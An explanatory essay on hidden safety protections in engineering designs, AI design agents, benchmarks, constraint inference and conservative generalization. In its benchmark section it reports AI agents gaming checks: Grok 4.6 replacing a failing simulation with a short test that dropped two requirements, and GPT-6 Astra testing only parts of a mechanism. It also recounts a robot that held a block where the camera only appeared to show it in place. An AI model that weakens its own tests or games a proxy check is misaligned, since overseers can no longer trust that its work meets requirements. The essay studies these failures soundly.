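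The procedure offers a simpler explanation for this than caution learned from existing designs. Early drafts usually had a factor above 5, and the agents removed material after each analysis. The work ended once a design passed all the checks, which was likely to happen soon after the factor fell below 5. A program that minimized weight and ran to completion would end with a factor close to 2.

Without finite element feedback, between 50 and 80 percent of each model's designs had factors above 5, but 29 percent of the designs from Claude Opus 4.5 had factors below 2. These percentages are rough, because only 27 designs across all four models were made without feedback. They still suggest that the agents could not reliably judge strength without the analysis.

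Extra strength of this kind is also a poor substitute for specific protections. The safety factor covers yielding under the stated loads, but a part five times as strong as necessary may still have only one load path. The margin depends on the range in the instructions, so a client who lowered the upper limit from 5 to 2.5 would remove most of it.

### Newer models and the tests they skip

Models released later in 2026 can design working mechanisms, which is a different task from meeting strength requirements. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in October on 46 mechanisms, from scissors to a mechanical alarm clock. Each model had three hours per mechanism and a system that turned the required functions into physical simulations and reported what went wrong. The table shows how many mechanisms passed every test.

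| Model | Low complexity (11) | Medium (20) | High (15) | Total (46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9 | 18 | 5 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 12 | 1 | 22 |
| Grok 4.6 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |

Grok 4.6 solved 36 mechanisms when it had up to eight attempts at each and access to its earlier records. These results are much better than the older models' scores on Hephaestus-CCX, but the benchmarks are too different to compare directly.

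Success depended heavily on who chose the tests. When GPT-6 Astra had a simulator but chose what to simulate, it solved 8 mechanisms instead of 22. For the alarm clock, it tested the timekeeping and the striker separately but never the whole sequence of setting, triggering and stopping the alarm. In the finished clock, a wheel collided with the alarm lever. Grok's simulation of a ratchet screwdriver under load failed for numerical reasons, so during a repair it replaced the simulation with a short test that no longer covered two of the requirements.

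A mechanism can also pass a short test and fail in repeated use. Fable 5.1 designed a gripper that held an object once, but the object tipped over on release and the second grasp missed it. Zhang and colleagues found the problem because their test required two grasps in a row without resetting the object. Fable then widened the pads and the support, and the gripper passed.

Engineers should decide on the list of tests before the model starts, run the whole list after every revision, and not let the model remove anything from it. The list should cover the established design's known protections, even if no customer or code requires them.

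### Benchmarks check only written requirements

A design that passes any of these benchmarks has met only the conditions the benchmark's makers thought to include. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their source files sometimes lack complete information about materials, tolerances, operating conditions and design intent. Their stress analysis also leaves out buckling and heat. If a model invented the wooden I-joist today, its design could pass every strength and stiffness check and still burn through within minutes in a fire.

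*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026), a case study of GPT-6 Astra, provides the most direct evidence on unstated requirements. It found that the model could choose dimensions, plan assemblies and correct some errors with load calculations, but still had weaknesses in "local detail and implicit engineering requirements" that it could not reliably find and fix by itself. Detailing rules are usually both local and implicit, so this finding is a reason to be particularly cautious about them. However, the study covers only one model and does not show how often a missing detail would have made a product dangerous.

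Even a judgment that a design is feasible rests on assumptions, which may be unstated. In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026), researchers asked a language model to choose robot components directly and could not verify any of its 30 designs as feasible. They then had the model write out the relationships and limits for people to inspect before an optimizer chose the components. Different engineering assumptions led to substantially different sets of feasible designs. A written list of assumptions may still be incomplete, but an experienced engineer can notice a missing hazard more easily in a list than in a finished shape.

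### Whether language models know the reasons

A generator trained only on shapes has no access to the reasons behind them. A language model may have learned from textbooks, building codes and accident reports that explain why inside corners need fillets and why long, light bridges need stiffening. It could add a protection that the brief does not mention. This is plausible if the reason for the protection has been published, but much less so if the protection is a habit that no one has recorded. For a feature that survived through selection alone, there may be no explanation to learn.

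An AI model can also know a reason without using it. In *Implicit Intelligence* (February 2026), Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested this outside engineering by giving AI agents simple requests on a simulated phone. For example, an agent asked to delete old documents to free up space should first check that they are backed up and do not belong to active projects. The request does not mention these conditions, but the agent can discover them by exploring the phone.

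The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, satisfied every condition in 48.3 percent of 205 such scenarios. GPT-5 scored 44.9 percent, higher than the newer GPT-5.1 (20.5 percent) and GPT-5.2 (33.7 percent). Agents often failed because they acted without looking for relevant information.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded every scenario that all the leading models passed in screening, so the test is harder than ordinary use and its figures do not measure how often agents fail at everyday requests. The models are also older than Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In engineering, agents may fail less often than they did in the test when a protection is one that every textbook explains. They probably fail more often with other protections, because the phone always contained the information the agent needed, and an engineering file may not.

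### A test with a withheld requirement

None of these benchmarks removes a known protective requirement from a brief and checks whether the design meets it anyway. Such a test would show directly whether a model adds protections that the brief doesn't ask for. The hidden checks in the CAD editing test come closest, but the features they covered were already in the program the model received.

Floor joists would make a good first case. Researchers could ask a model for the lightest joist for a house with an unfinished basement, using three versions of the brief:

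- one that requires the joist to carry half its allowable load for 15.5 minutes in a standard fire
- one that is identical but does not mention fire
- one that does not mention fire but supplies a solid 2x10 and asks for a version with less wood

They would calculate the fire endurance of every design and test a few in a furnace. Suppose 90 of 100 designs pass when the brief mentions fire, and 60 of 100 pass when it does not. The difference of 30 percentage points has a 95 percent margin of error of about 11, so withholding the requirement would clearly have lowered the pass rate. The third version would show whether starting from the original helps.

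A high pass rate without the requirement could still come from imitation, so the researchers should also change the circumstances. If the brief says that the basement has automatic sprinklers, the building code no longer requires a covering under the joists. A model that understands why the covering is there might then leave it out and explain why, while one that only imitates existing floors would probably keep it. The researchers could also include a traditional feature that has no protective function. A model that keeps this feature as consistently as the real protections is probably not distinguishing between them.

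In a separate session, the researchers could ask the same model to list the hazards of a lightweight floor. If the list includes fire but the model's designs don't account for it, engineers could improve the designs by asking the model to list hazards first. If the list omits fire, someone has to supply the fire safety requirement.

The test would need many different protections, including obscure ones, because the danger of I-joists in fires is well publicized. It still would not cover protections that nobody has discovered. Researchers could get closer to that problem with a generator that learns only from shapes, not text. They could train it on thousands of trusses that all survive the loss of any one member, without giving it this information, and count how many of its own trusses do the same. The result would show how well a generator preserves a protection that is recorded only in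 the shapes of the designs.

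## Turning unwritten protections into written requirements

Once a protection is a written requirement, every later design change has to satisfy it, even if the change comes from an optimizer, an AI model or a person who doesn't know the protection's history. But engineers must first work out what to write. They can ask experienced people, review what changed, look for patterns in existing designs, or calculate which gaps in a specification matter.

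| Starting point | What the engineer does | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| People | Interviews experts, reads old records, studies how experts work | Habits that nobody notices or can explain |
| Changes | Asks what each alteration could make worse | Effects that no reviewer thinks of |
| Existing designs | Looks for attractive options that designers consistently avoided | Why they avoided them, and protections that cost nothing |
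| Questions | Calculates whether the possible answers would change the design much | Possibilities that nobody listed |

### Interviews and records

Interviews are the main way of bringing out tacit knowledge, according to Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*. People leave things out because they don't realize they know them or struggle to explain them. A general question such as "Is there anything else we should know?" is therefore unlikely to get far. Concrete cases work better, for example in these steps:

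1. Pick one unexplained feature and ask the expert what would happen without it.
2. Show the expert several altered versions of the design and ask which ones to reject.
3. Draft a rule that states when it applies, what to do and why.
4. Try the draft on an unfamiliar case and ask the expert where it gives the wrong answer.

The last step looks for the rule's limits, which the designers of the Quebec Bridge did not know.

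Where the interview takes place can matter too. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineer Mary Shaw (2026) recalls visiting a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. The room gave the company less control than it expected, because experienced operators no longer walked through the plant, where they had anticipated trouble from a new smell or a changed sound. An interviewer might have noticed this protection by walking the plant with them, but would probably have missed it by asking only about gauges and settings.

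When the experts have left, written records are an alternative, but the reasons in them can be hard to extract. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) describes this problem in software projects, where programmers discuss each proposed change in written comments. One comment may deal with speed, structure and consistency, and discussion of a single concern is scattered over many comments. Sometimes a reviewer proposes a solution without giving the reason, which is in another document.

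Language models can help sort such records, but they cannot recover a reason that nobody recorded. Shaw reports that researchers at a 2026 conference on software architecture used AI to reconstruct the structure of programs from their code. They largely recovered the parts and their connections, but not the ideas behind that structure. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (2025) found a similar weakness when it asked models to infer the intentions behind engineering designs. The answers often relied on generic reasoning or ignored constraints that engineers take for granted. Those models are now old, but a newer model would still have to guess at whatever the file leaves out.

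AI can also conduct the interviews. Breaux and Singhal cite an experiment in which AI interviewers questioned simulated clients and made mistakes similar to those of human interviewers. The expert still has to be available. Shaw reports that Ford found it had lost critical knowledge by trying to replace people with AI, and that it is now trying to rehire senior engineers.

### Rules drawn from what experts do

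An expert can use a skill without being able to explain it, so a language model might find the rule behind it by studying the expert's work. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They gave GPT-4o 320 conversations that each ended with a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. A typical result had eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort and asking questions that lead to the right answer.

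The comparison guide had three steps, which earlier researchers had developed from interviews with four expert tutors. GPT-4o used each guide to reply to 122 new mistakes, and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human-sounding they were. Replies based on the model's own guide scored an average of 0.246 points higher than those based on the interviews.

In a second experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote the replies themselves. Those without guidance scored 0.843 points below the experts on the average of usefulness and caring. Those with the interview guide scored 0.429 points below the experts, and those with the guide drawn from conversations roughly matched them. The two guided groups differed by 0.517 points.

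These gains are less relevant to engineering than the title suggests, because they were mainly in caring and tone. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment. Some of the advantage of the model's guide may also have come from its form. It gave direct instructions that a beginner can follow at once, such as opening with encouragement, while the interview guide listed options for classifying errors and choosing strategies, with about ten choices at two of its steps. GPT-4o did the scoring, but its overall scores agreed fairly well with those of experienced tutors (rank correlation 0.71).

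An engineering firm could try the same approach with junior engineers' drawings and their seniors' corrections. It would need many examples, because guides based on only one to three conversations gave poor and unstable results. It would also need a capable model, since guides written by an older one, Claude 3 Haiku, worked no better than having no guide. Checking the rules would be the hardest part, because a tutor's reply can be scored immediately, while a drawing that follows a bad safety rule may look fine for years. The senior engineers should therefore review each proposed rule alongside the corrections it came from.

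### Reviewing what changed

Engineers usually start from an older design, so a review can concentrate on the differences. Toyota's method, called design review based on failure mode, came from the engineer Tatsuhiko Yoshimura. He held that engineers should leave a good design alone where they can, and that problems tend to start where something changes. A review along these lines has five steps:

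1. List every difference from the proven design, including new suppliers, manufacturing processes and conditions of use.
2. For each altered part, write down everything the old part did, not just its main job.
3. Ask how the change could interfere with each of those functions, and what the user would then experience.
4. Have experienced people from outside the project look for concerns the designers missed, preferably with the old and new parts in front of them.
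5. Answer each concern with a design change, a test or a production check, and make a named person responsible for it.

The second step can reveal an unwritten protection. For a solid floor joist, the list should include "keeps the floor up for some minutes in a fire" as well as "carries the floor". Whether it does depends on who takes part, since a structural engineer might leave fire out, while a firefighter would probably mention it first.

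Reviewers may also not know that other people depend on a feature. Shaw describes a software component that measured wafers in a semiconductor factory and collected some data only for internal use. When its developer changed that data to suit a new process, other users complained because they had come to rely on it without telling him. Even correcting an error could cause problems for users who had already compensated for it. Similarly, the Cardington floors depended on mesh that was intended to control cracking.

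Small changes can add up unnoticed. If each of ten revisions removes 2 percent of a part's strength, the final part is 18 percent weaker than the original, though reviewers never saw a loss of more than 2 percent at once. Reviewers should compare each version with the last well-proven design as well as the previous version. They should also list changes in how and where unchanged parts are used. The Ariane 5 guidance unit was almost identical to Ariane 4's, but the rocket's flight path differed in ways that mattered.

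Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who advised the company ICI on safety, gave the simpler advice to find out why equipment was installed before removing it, and why a procedure was adopted before abandoning it. At Exxon's Bayway refinery, this would have meant finding out what the shut-off valve was for before wedging it open. The advice makes the person who wants the change responsible for the search, which is sensible because that person has the most reason to assume the equipment is useless. It does not supply the answer, though, and failing to find a reason is not evidence that there never was one.

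Kletz also argued that organizations forget accidents because the people who remember them move on. NASA has tried to prevent this with a database of lessons from its projects, the Lessons Learned Information System. But in 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NASA's managers did not routinely collect or share lessons. Ten years later NASA's own inspector general found that project managers rarely consulted the database or added to it. Engineers see a lesson in a database only if they think to search for it, but they have to check the documents that contain requirements anyway. A lesson that matters for safety should therefore lead to a change in a standard, a drawing note or a test.

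### Inferring a constraint from existing designs

When nobody is left to ask, the designs offer some evidence. If designers never chose an available option that was lighter or cheaper, something may have ruled it out. Scobee and Sastry turned this reasoning into a calculation in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They developed it for routes through a space, but it also works for designs.

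The engineer starts with a written objective, such as low weight, and assumes that designers usually choose options with good scores, though not always the best. If R is the score of an option, its probability is proportional to e^R. Adding a constraint removes some options and spreads their probability over the rest. If the removed options had a total probability of p, each remaining option becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. For N independent designs that all obey the constraint:

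probability of the data with the constraint ÷ probability without it = (1/(1 − p))^N

Suppose that if designers only tried to use as little wood as possible, 80 percent of I-joists would have thin webs. An engineer examines ten joists and finds no thin webs. A minimum thickness would rule out thin webs, leaving only the other 20 percent of options and making each of them five times as likely. The observations from all ten joists are therefore 5¹⁰, or about ten million, times as likely with the minimum as without it.

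This calculation can also combine several constraints. Scobee and Sastry's program adds the constraint that explains the most, recalculates, and stops when the next one would improve the fit too little. Without some such limit, the best-fitting answer would be to forbid everything that does not appear in the examples, which for a designer would mean copying old designs exactly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the method as a trade-off between explaining the examples and keeping the set of constraints small.

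In one test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The program correctly inferred from their paths that there was an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three clear squares as blocked.

### Why ten million to one does not mean safety

The ratio compares a thickness limit with no limit at all, not the possible reasons for a limit. Thin webs may have burned through too quickly, the factory's saws may have been unable to cut thin panels, thin panels may have cost more, or everyone may have copied the first successful joist. We would expect ten joists without thin webs under any of these explanations, so the data can't be used to choose among them. An engineer who thought there was a 30 percent chance that any such limit was for safety should still think so after seeing all ten.

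In Scobee and Sastry's example, a car never exceeds 100 kilometers an hour because of a speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 meters per second squared because its engine cannot. Their method treats both limits as constraints, although only the speed limit protects anyone.

The ratio is also sensitive to the written objective. An objective that leaves out cost may badly overestimate how attractive thin webs were. If a fuller objective predicted only 10 percent thin webs, the ratio would fall from ten million to about 2.9. The ratio is also valid only if the ten designs are independent. If nine manufacturers copied the tenth, the ten joists reflect a single decision and the ratio is only 5.

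Searching many features at once produces false alarms. Suppose an engineer checks 100 unconstrained features, and the objective predicts that each will appear in 20 percent of designs. The chance that a given feature is missing from all ten examples is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so about eleven features would look forbidden by luck. More examples reduce these false alarms, as Scobee and Sastry found in their simulations.

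The method can also miss real protections. If the objective already makes an unsafe option unattractive, the option's absence is little evidence of a protection. An option with a predicted share of 1 percent would give a ratio of only 1.1 after ten designs. The method is therefore poor at detecting protections that require no sacrifice in the objective. A single exception can also hide a protection, because the program accepts only constraints that every example obeys. If one of the ten joists had a thin web because it was meant for a house with sprinklers, the program would reject the thickness limit.

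To find the reason, an engineer needs cases in which the explanations predict different things, such as joists made for places without a fire risk. If fire was the reason for thick webs, about 80 percent of those joists should have thin ones. If none of ten such joists has a thin web, that result is about ten million times less likely under the fire explanation than under one that rules out thin webs everywhere, such as saws that couldn't cut them. If a factory bought better saws and kept making thick webs, that would be evidence against the saw explanation. Habit is the hardest explanation to exclude, because it may have begun as a response to a hazard that people later forgot.

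### Better inference and its limits

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, look for constraints by making small changes to an expert's actions in a simulation. If a change improves the score over the whole task, they treat the altered version as probably forbidden, because the expert did not choose it. Like training on invalid designs, this gives the program bad examples to learn from, but nobody has to identify or build them. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and real forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method that also needed data from possibly unsafe behavior.

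An engineer could similarly alter each dimension of an established design and note which changes would save weight without breaking a written rule. This would produce a useful list of features to investigate, but not every feature on it would reflect a constraint. The supporting proof assumes that the expert found the best possible solution, while engineers often stop at a design that is good enough, so some of the missed improvements will be ones that nobody had time to find.

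A constraint inferred from one system may also be wrong for another. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) give the example of a driver avoiding a tree. A careful driver stays out of any position from which hitting the tree is unavoidable. They proved that safe driving alone cannot show whether the driver was trying to avoid just the tree or the larger area that includes those positions, and that the standard method recovers the larger area. That area is bigger for a car with weaker brakes, so a boundary inferred from a car with stronger brakes would be unsafe for it.

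A temperature limit inferred from a chemical reactor's records would reflect how quickly that reactor's cooling system works, so a copy with a smaller pump might need a lower limit. The requirement should therefore name the equipment that the records came from.

Choosing which examples to collect can make inference more efficient. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method for requesting new expert demonstrations from the starting points and goals that would most reduce uncertainty about the constraints. In engineering, this could mean asking an experienced designer to sketch a joist for an unusual building instead of collecting ten more ordinary joist designs.

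### What people have left undisturbed

Sometimes there is only one example, such as an old plant that many people have modified. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that the present condition of a place is already evidence of what people want. In their main example, a robot has instructions to reach a door, and the shortest path goes through a vase that the instructions don't mention. A person called Alice has been moving around the room for some time, and many of the routes she could have taken would have broken the vase. It is still intact, so she was probably avoiding it.

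Their program tests sets of preferences, calculates how Alice would probably have behaved under each, and selects the set that best explains the room as the robot finds it. The longer the vase has stood there undisturbed, the stronger the evidence that she cares about it.

The method is more flexible than a rule against changing anything. In one test, a toy train moved around the room, and a robot programmed to prevent change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. In another test, where the train was still running and one of two batteries was gone, Shah and colleagues' program inferred that the robot could use the other battery to keep the train going. Similarly, a feature that engineers have repeatedly altered without trouble is less likely to need strict protection than one they have kept through every rebuild, especially if keeping it was expensive.

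The reason can remain unclear here too. In the battery test, the program could not tell a wish to keep the train running from a wish to get rid of batteries. It also failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, because the vase's survival was no evidence of what she wanted. Similarly, an old plant provides no evidence about hazards its operators never came near.

Shah and colleagues illustrate another gap in the method with oxygen. People want oxygen in the air, but they did nothing to put it there, so the method would not infer that they care about it. The air that happened to cool an air conditioner's compressor was a protection of this kind. Designers gave up nothing to get it, so the design did not show that anyone had chosen it.

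All of these tests took place in small simulated rooms, and the program had access to the rules governing them. The researchers also gave it a list of features to consider, including the number of broken vases. An engineer applying the same reasoning to a real plant would first have to draw up such a list.

### Asking only the questions that matter

If someone can still answer questions, the engineer has to decide which to ask. A specification may leave dozens of details open, and most may not matter. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Consequence-Guided Clarification*, choose questions by calculating how much the answers would change the design. They work with topology optimization and measure each design by its compliance, or how far it gives way under load. Their method has five steps:

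1. List the details that the specification leaves open, and the plausible values of each. A "reading" is one complete set of values.
2. Calculate the best design for every reading.
3. Test each of these designs under every reading that is still possible.
4. Accept a design if its compliance is never more than 5 percent above the best for that reading.
5. If no design passes, ask the question whose least helpful answer would still leave the smallest worst-case excess. Remove the readings that the answer rules out and test again.

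If three questions are not enough, the method accepts no design.

A simple example shows why the designs have to be tested under other readings. Two springs share one unit of material. The first gets x and the second gets 1 − x, and each spring's stiffness is the cube of its share. The specification leaves open a number θ between 0 and 1 that sets the forces on them, θ² on the first and (1 − θ)² on the second. The compliance is:

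C = θ⁴/x³ + (1 − θ)⁴/(1 − x)³

The best choice is always x = θ, which gives a compliance of exactly 1. But an engineer who assumes θ = 0.5 will divide the material equally, and if θ is really 0.2, the compliance of that design is 3.29. Comparing only the best results would miss this effect of θ, because the best compliance is the same for every θ.

Yang and Wang tested the method on 36 incompletely specified examples from research papers, with 134 interpretations in all. In 26 of the 36, the design for the default interpretation failed under at least one other plausible interpretation. Their method took 105 questions, compared with 188 for asking about every open detail. Both totals exclude questions about the direction of the load and the amount of material, which Yang and Wang always asked if the paper did not give those details.

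Most of the reduction in questions came from checking consequences rather than from choosing questions cleverly. Yang and Wang needed 117 questions when they checked only the default design and asked about the details in a fixed order. An engineer can therefore get most of the benefit by testing, before asking about a detail, whether the current design would still work if the answer were different.

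In this study, a design failed if it exceeded the 5 percent tolerance or broke a geometric rule, so a failed design was not necessarily dangerous. Many failures occurred because a shifted load fell on empty space. When the researchers put solid material around every possible load position and stopped using loads and supports at single points, 20 of the 36 default designs still failed. They also simulated the answers and assumed they were always correct. The faster version of the method needed about 4.6 extra reference designs for each question it avoided, so asking every question is better when answers are quick and inexpensive to get.

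The check covers only the possibilities on the list. Yang and Wang found that a design could pass under every listed reading but fail severely under one just outside the list. Similarly, fail-safe topology optimization protects only against listed damage. A list for a floor joist might cover the span, the spacing and the weight of the furniture. If nobody adds "fire in the basement", none of the method's questions will cover it, even if the limit allows more questions.

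The check can also miss a question because of how it measures consequences. Reversing a single load leaves the compliance unchanged, so the check would never flag whether the load pushes up or down as a question to ask. That could be the most important question for a concrete beam with steel only along the bottom, where it resists downward loads. Yang and Wang avoided the problem by always asking about the load's direction. Engineers can likewise always ask about fire, corrosion, misuse and other hazards that their calculation leaves out.

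### Writing the requirement

How to word the requirement depends on how much the engineer has learned. If the engineer knows the hazard, the requirement should state the result people need, such as a joist that carries half its allowable load for 15.5 minutes in a standard fire. Designers can then meet it with a thicker web, a coating or something new. Requiring a particular web thickness would be easier to check, but it could allow a joist that fails early for another reason, as the exemption for 2x10s does.

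An engineer who has only inferred a pattern from existing designs does not know what result to require, so the best available requirement is a limit on the feature itself. A note should state how weak the basis is: "Minimum web thickness inferred from ten joists by three manufacturers. Reason unknown. Investigate before reducing." A later engineer can then look for the reason without mistaking the number for a tested safety limit.

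Kletz recommended that every code and instruction include the reasons for it, with accounts of accidents that it would have prevented. This takes a few lines, and anyone changing the rule will see the history. Any required minimum also needs to be set carefully, because an optimized design will usually only just meet it. If the old joists lasted 18 minutes and the new minimum is 15.5, the other two and a half minutes are still an unwritten protection.

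## Deciding how closely to follow existing designs

If some features remain unexplained after interviews, a search of the records and a study of existing designs, the engineer can keep the new design close to old ones that have worked. This may preserve protections nobody has identified, but only if the new design resembles the old ones in the respects those protections depend on. It will also carry over any waste in the old designs.

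### A narrow boundary around known examples

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed a general form of this rule for AI systems. He wanted an AI that learns a category from examples to find a simple rule that admits as few things as possible. *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates this with numbers. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is simple and fits these examples, but it also admits numbers in the billions. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" admits only nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" only seven. A list of the four examples is narrower still, but it allows nothing new.

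His main example is an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat, after seeing five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may have nothing to do with poison, because none of the ten examples was poisonous. Showing the AI a bad burrito containing botulinum toxin might not teach it to avoid ricin, and adding one with ricin might not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. A narrow boundary around the good burritos could exclude all three poisons without anyone naming them, since those burritos contained nothing like them. An engineer who stays close to proven designs hopes to avoid unlisted hazards in the same way.

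Yudkowsky stressed that closeness must be judged by causes rather than appearances. Two burritos can look identical in a photograph when only one is poisonous, so the boundary should be drawn around burritos rather than pictures of them. A cautious AI would also follow the usual method of production, cooking ingredients from a store instead of assembling a burrito with microscopic machines.

A comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives a real case that the commenter heard from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her group had trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot held the block far from the slot, at a point where it appeared on camera to be inside. The commenter recalled that information about the robot's joint positions fixed the problem. Drawings and strength calculations can mislead an engineer in the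 same way, because two designs can look the same in them but differ in what keeps them safe.

Yudkowsky also warned that a powerful optimizer might find loopholes in any definition of "conservative". Suppose an engineer limits each of ten dimensions to the range found in old designs. A program that minimizes weight may set all ten to their lowest values. If a tenth of old designs were near the bottom of each range, and the dimensions varied independently, only one design in ten billion would be near the bottom of all ten. The engineer therefore needs to limit combinations of dimensions too. Yudkowsky suggested having the AI flag unusual steps for a person to check, which would let an engineer approve a departure after a suitable test.

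### Christiano's objection

Christiano (2016), another AI safety researcher, objected that the burrito example combines two problems. In one, the AI has to extend the idea of a burrito correctly from a few samples, which he considered hopeless. In the other, some process can judge whether any object is a burrito given enough time, and the AI only has to avoid mistakes. In this second case, an AI that can learn which objects are definitely burritos will earn good scores by making those, so it will behave cautiously without anyone designing a cautious boundary.

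Yudkowsky replied that building such a judge seemed much harder than generalizing narrowly from samples, and that the judge could miss poisons its builders didn't know about. Christiano thought the key question was how much more powerful the judge has to be than the producer. If the judge examines only 1 percent of the burritos, it can use 50 times the producer's resources on each and increase the total resources used by only half. He was unsure whether that would be enough, and called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for his approach.

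Engineers usually judge a design by testing it. If a furnace test can measure how long a joist lasts in a fire, the joist does not have to resemble a solid plank, so Christiano's objection is sound for hazards that engineers know how to test. Yudkowsky's reply is stronger for hazards that nobody has identified, because no test exists for them. Staying close to old designs is therefore most useful against hazards that the tests do not cover.

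### A danger nobody asked about

*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, describes a user who asks GPT-N, a hypothetical future language model, to design a cheap fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The generator works as requested, and the user publishes the plans. But anyone can easily turn the generator into a bomb, which GPT-N would have confirmed if the user had asked. Nobody can withdraw the plans once they have spread.

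Wentworth concludes that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on people asking the right questions. One reader replied that this was too obvious to be worth stating, since nothing is inherently safe, and that an argument about risk should show how likely and how serious the harm is. The defense of Wentworth's conclusion was an analogy to an airplane that had identical levers side by side for the flaps and the landing gear. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by mistake, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. A designer who solves such a problem once spares users from having to avoid it every time. Users who recognized 99 percent of hidden dangers would still miss about ten in a thousand dangerous designs.

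The same critic suspected that accident rates had been falling for centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and saw no reason the decline could not continue. This argument is persuasive for products that manufacturers can repair or recall, but learning from accidents helps little if the first one is a nuclear explosion. Another reader classified the scenario as misuse and recommended restricting access to powerful models. Restrictions would stop a malicious user, but a well-meaning user could still publish the plans without thinking of a bomb.

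A rule of staying close to existing designs would flag the garage generator at once, because nobody has ever operated one. The flag would give people a reason to look for a danger before publishing, though it would not reveal what the danger was. The rule would help less with a design that looked familiar but differed in one dangerous respect, unless someone had chosen to compare the designs in that respect.

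### What a design should be close in

Lighter floor joists matched solid ones in span and strength but not in fire endurance. Regulators face this problem whenever a manufacturer argues that a new product is equivalent to an old one, and they have written lists of what to compare.

The European Union has one of the stricter lists of conditions for relying on an existing design. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Clinical Evaluation* (2020), a guide from representatives of the member states, covers manufacturers who want to use clinical data from an existing device. The new device must match the old one in its technical, biological and clinical characteristics. Manufacturers must compare the finished devices, because processing can change how a material breaks down in the body even when the raw materials are identical. The devices must also have the same kind of user, since one meant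 for professionals may be less safe in a patient's home. A manufacturer may cite several older devices, but each must generally match the new one in every respect, so the manufacturer cannot cite one for its material and another for its shape.

Building codes let officials approve an unfamiliar material or method if it is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes. Corada's *Section 104 Duties and Powers of Building Official*, which reproduces California's rule, lists quality, strength, effectiveness, fire resistance, durability and safety as the points of comparison. Washington Administrative Code's *Alternative materials, design and methods of construction and equipment* has the same list. Listing fire resistance prompts an official to consider fire even when the manufacturer's argument is about strength. "Safety" is a weaker prompt because it doesn't name a hazard.

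US aviation rules treat a change to an aircraft as significant if it alters the general layout or the principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind the original approval. *Addendum to Final Report* (Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, 2026) recommends clearer definitions of these terms. Under its proposal, replacing an entire metal wing with a composite one would be significant even if the shape stayed the same, but changing the material of an individual part would not. That threshold may be sensible for deciding which regulations apply to a whole aircraft, but it is too coarse for finding unwritten protections, which can depend on parts as small as the switches in the Genesis capsule.

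An engineer can combine the useful parts of these rules in the following procedure:

1. Choose one existing design with a known record, and do not assemble a precedent from several designs.
2. List the ways the product could harm someone during manufacture, use, repair and disposal. Include people who never chose to use it, such as firefighters.
3. For each harm, write down the physical causes that affect it, including the material, the manufacturing process, the surroundings and the users.
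4. Add every unexplained feature of the old design, even if it has no connection with a known hazard.
5. Record the range of each item in the designs that share the good record, and which combinations have occurred.
6. Measure the finished product against those ranges. For anything outside them, restore the old feature or find new evidence.

Suppose a manufacturer has a long record with a machined metal bracket and wants to 3D-print one of the same shape from the same alloy. The comparison might look like this:

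| Feature | Harm it affects | Printed bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and hole spacing | Bolts tearing out | Same |
| Strength under a steady load | Breaking under overload | Same |
| Surface roughness and internal pores | Fatigue cracks | Outside the old range |
| Position and neighboring parts | Overheating, corrosion | Same |
| Unexplained groove on one side | Unknown | Same |

The manufacturer should judge the printed bracket by its worst mismatch and run fatigue tests on printed samples, because a fatigue crack can break a bracket however closely its other features match. An average similarity score would be 80 percent despite this risk, since the bracket matches on four features out of five.

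A series of small changes can also add up until the precedent no longer applies. *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997), a proposal from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes this problem in aircraft. Sometimes a single change is enough. In the early 1950s the FAA's predecessor let a company turn a single-engine light airplane into a twin-engine one by amending the original approval. The agency recognized that the second engine had made the airplane considerably more complex and greatly affected its handling, and then began requiring a new approval for any change in the number of engines.

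### What a good record proves

If a type of structure has never failed, its true failure rate may still be above zero. Suppose each structure has a probability p of failing in a year, and engineers have observed N structure-years without a failure. (A thousand buildings standing for ten years make 10,000 structure-years.) The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

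(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication.

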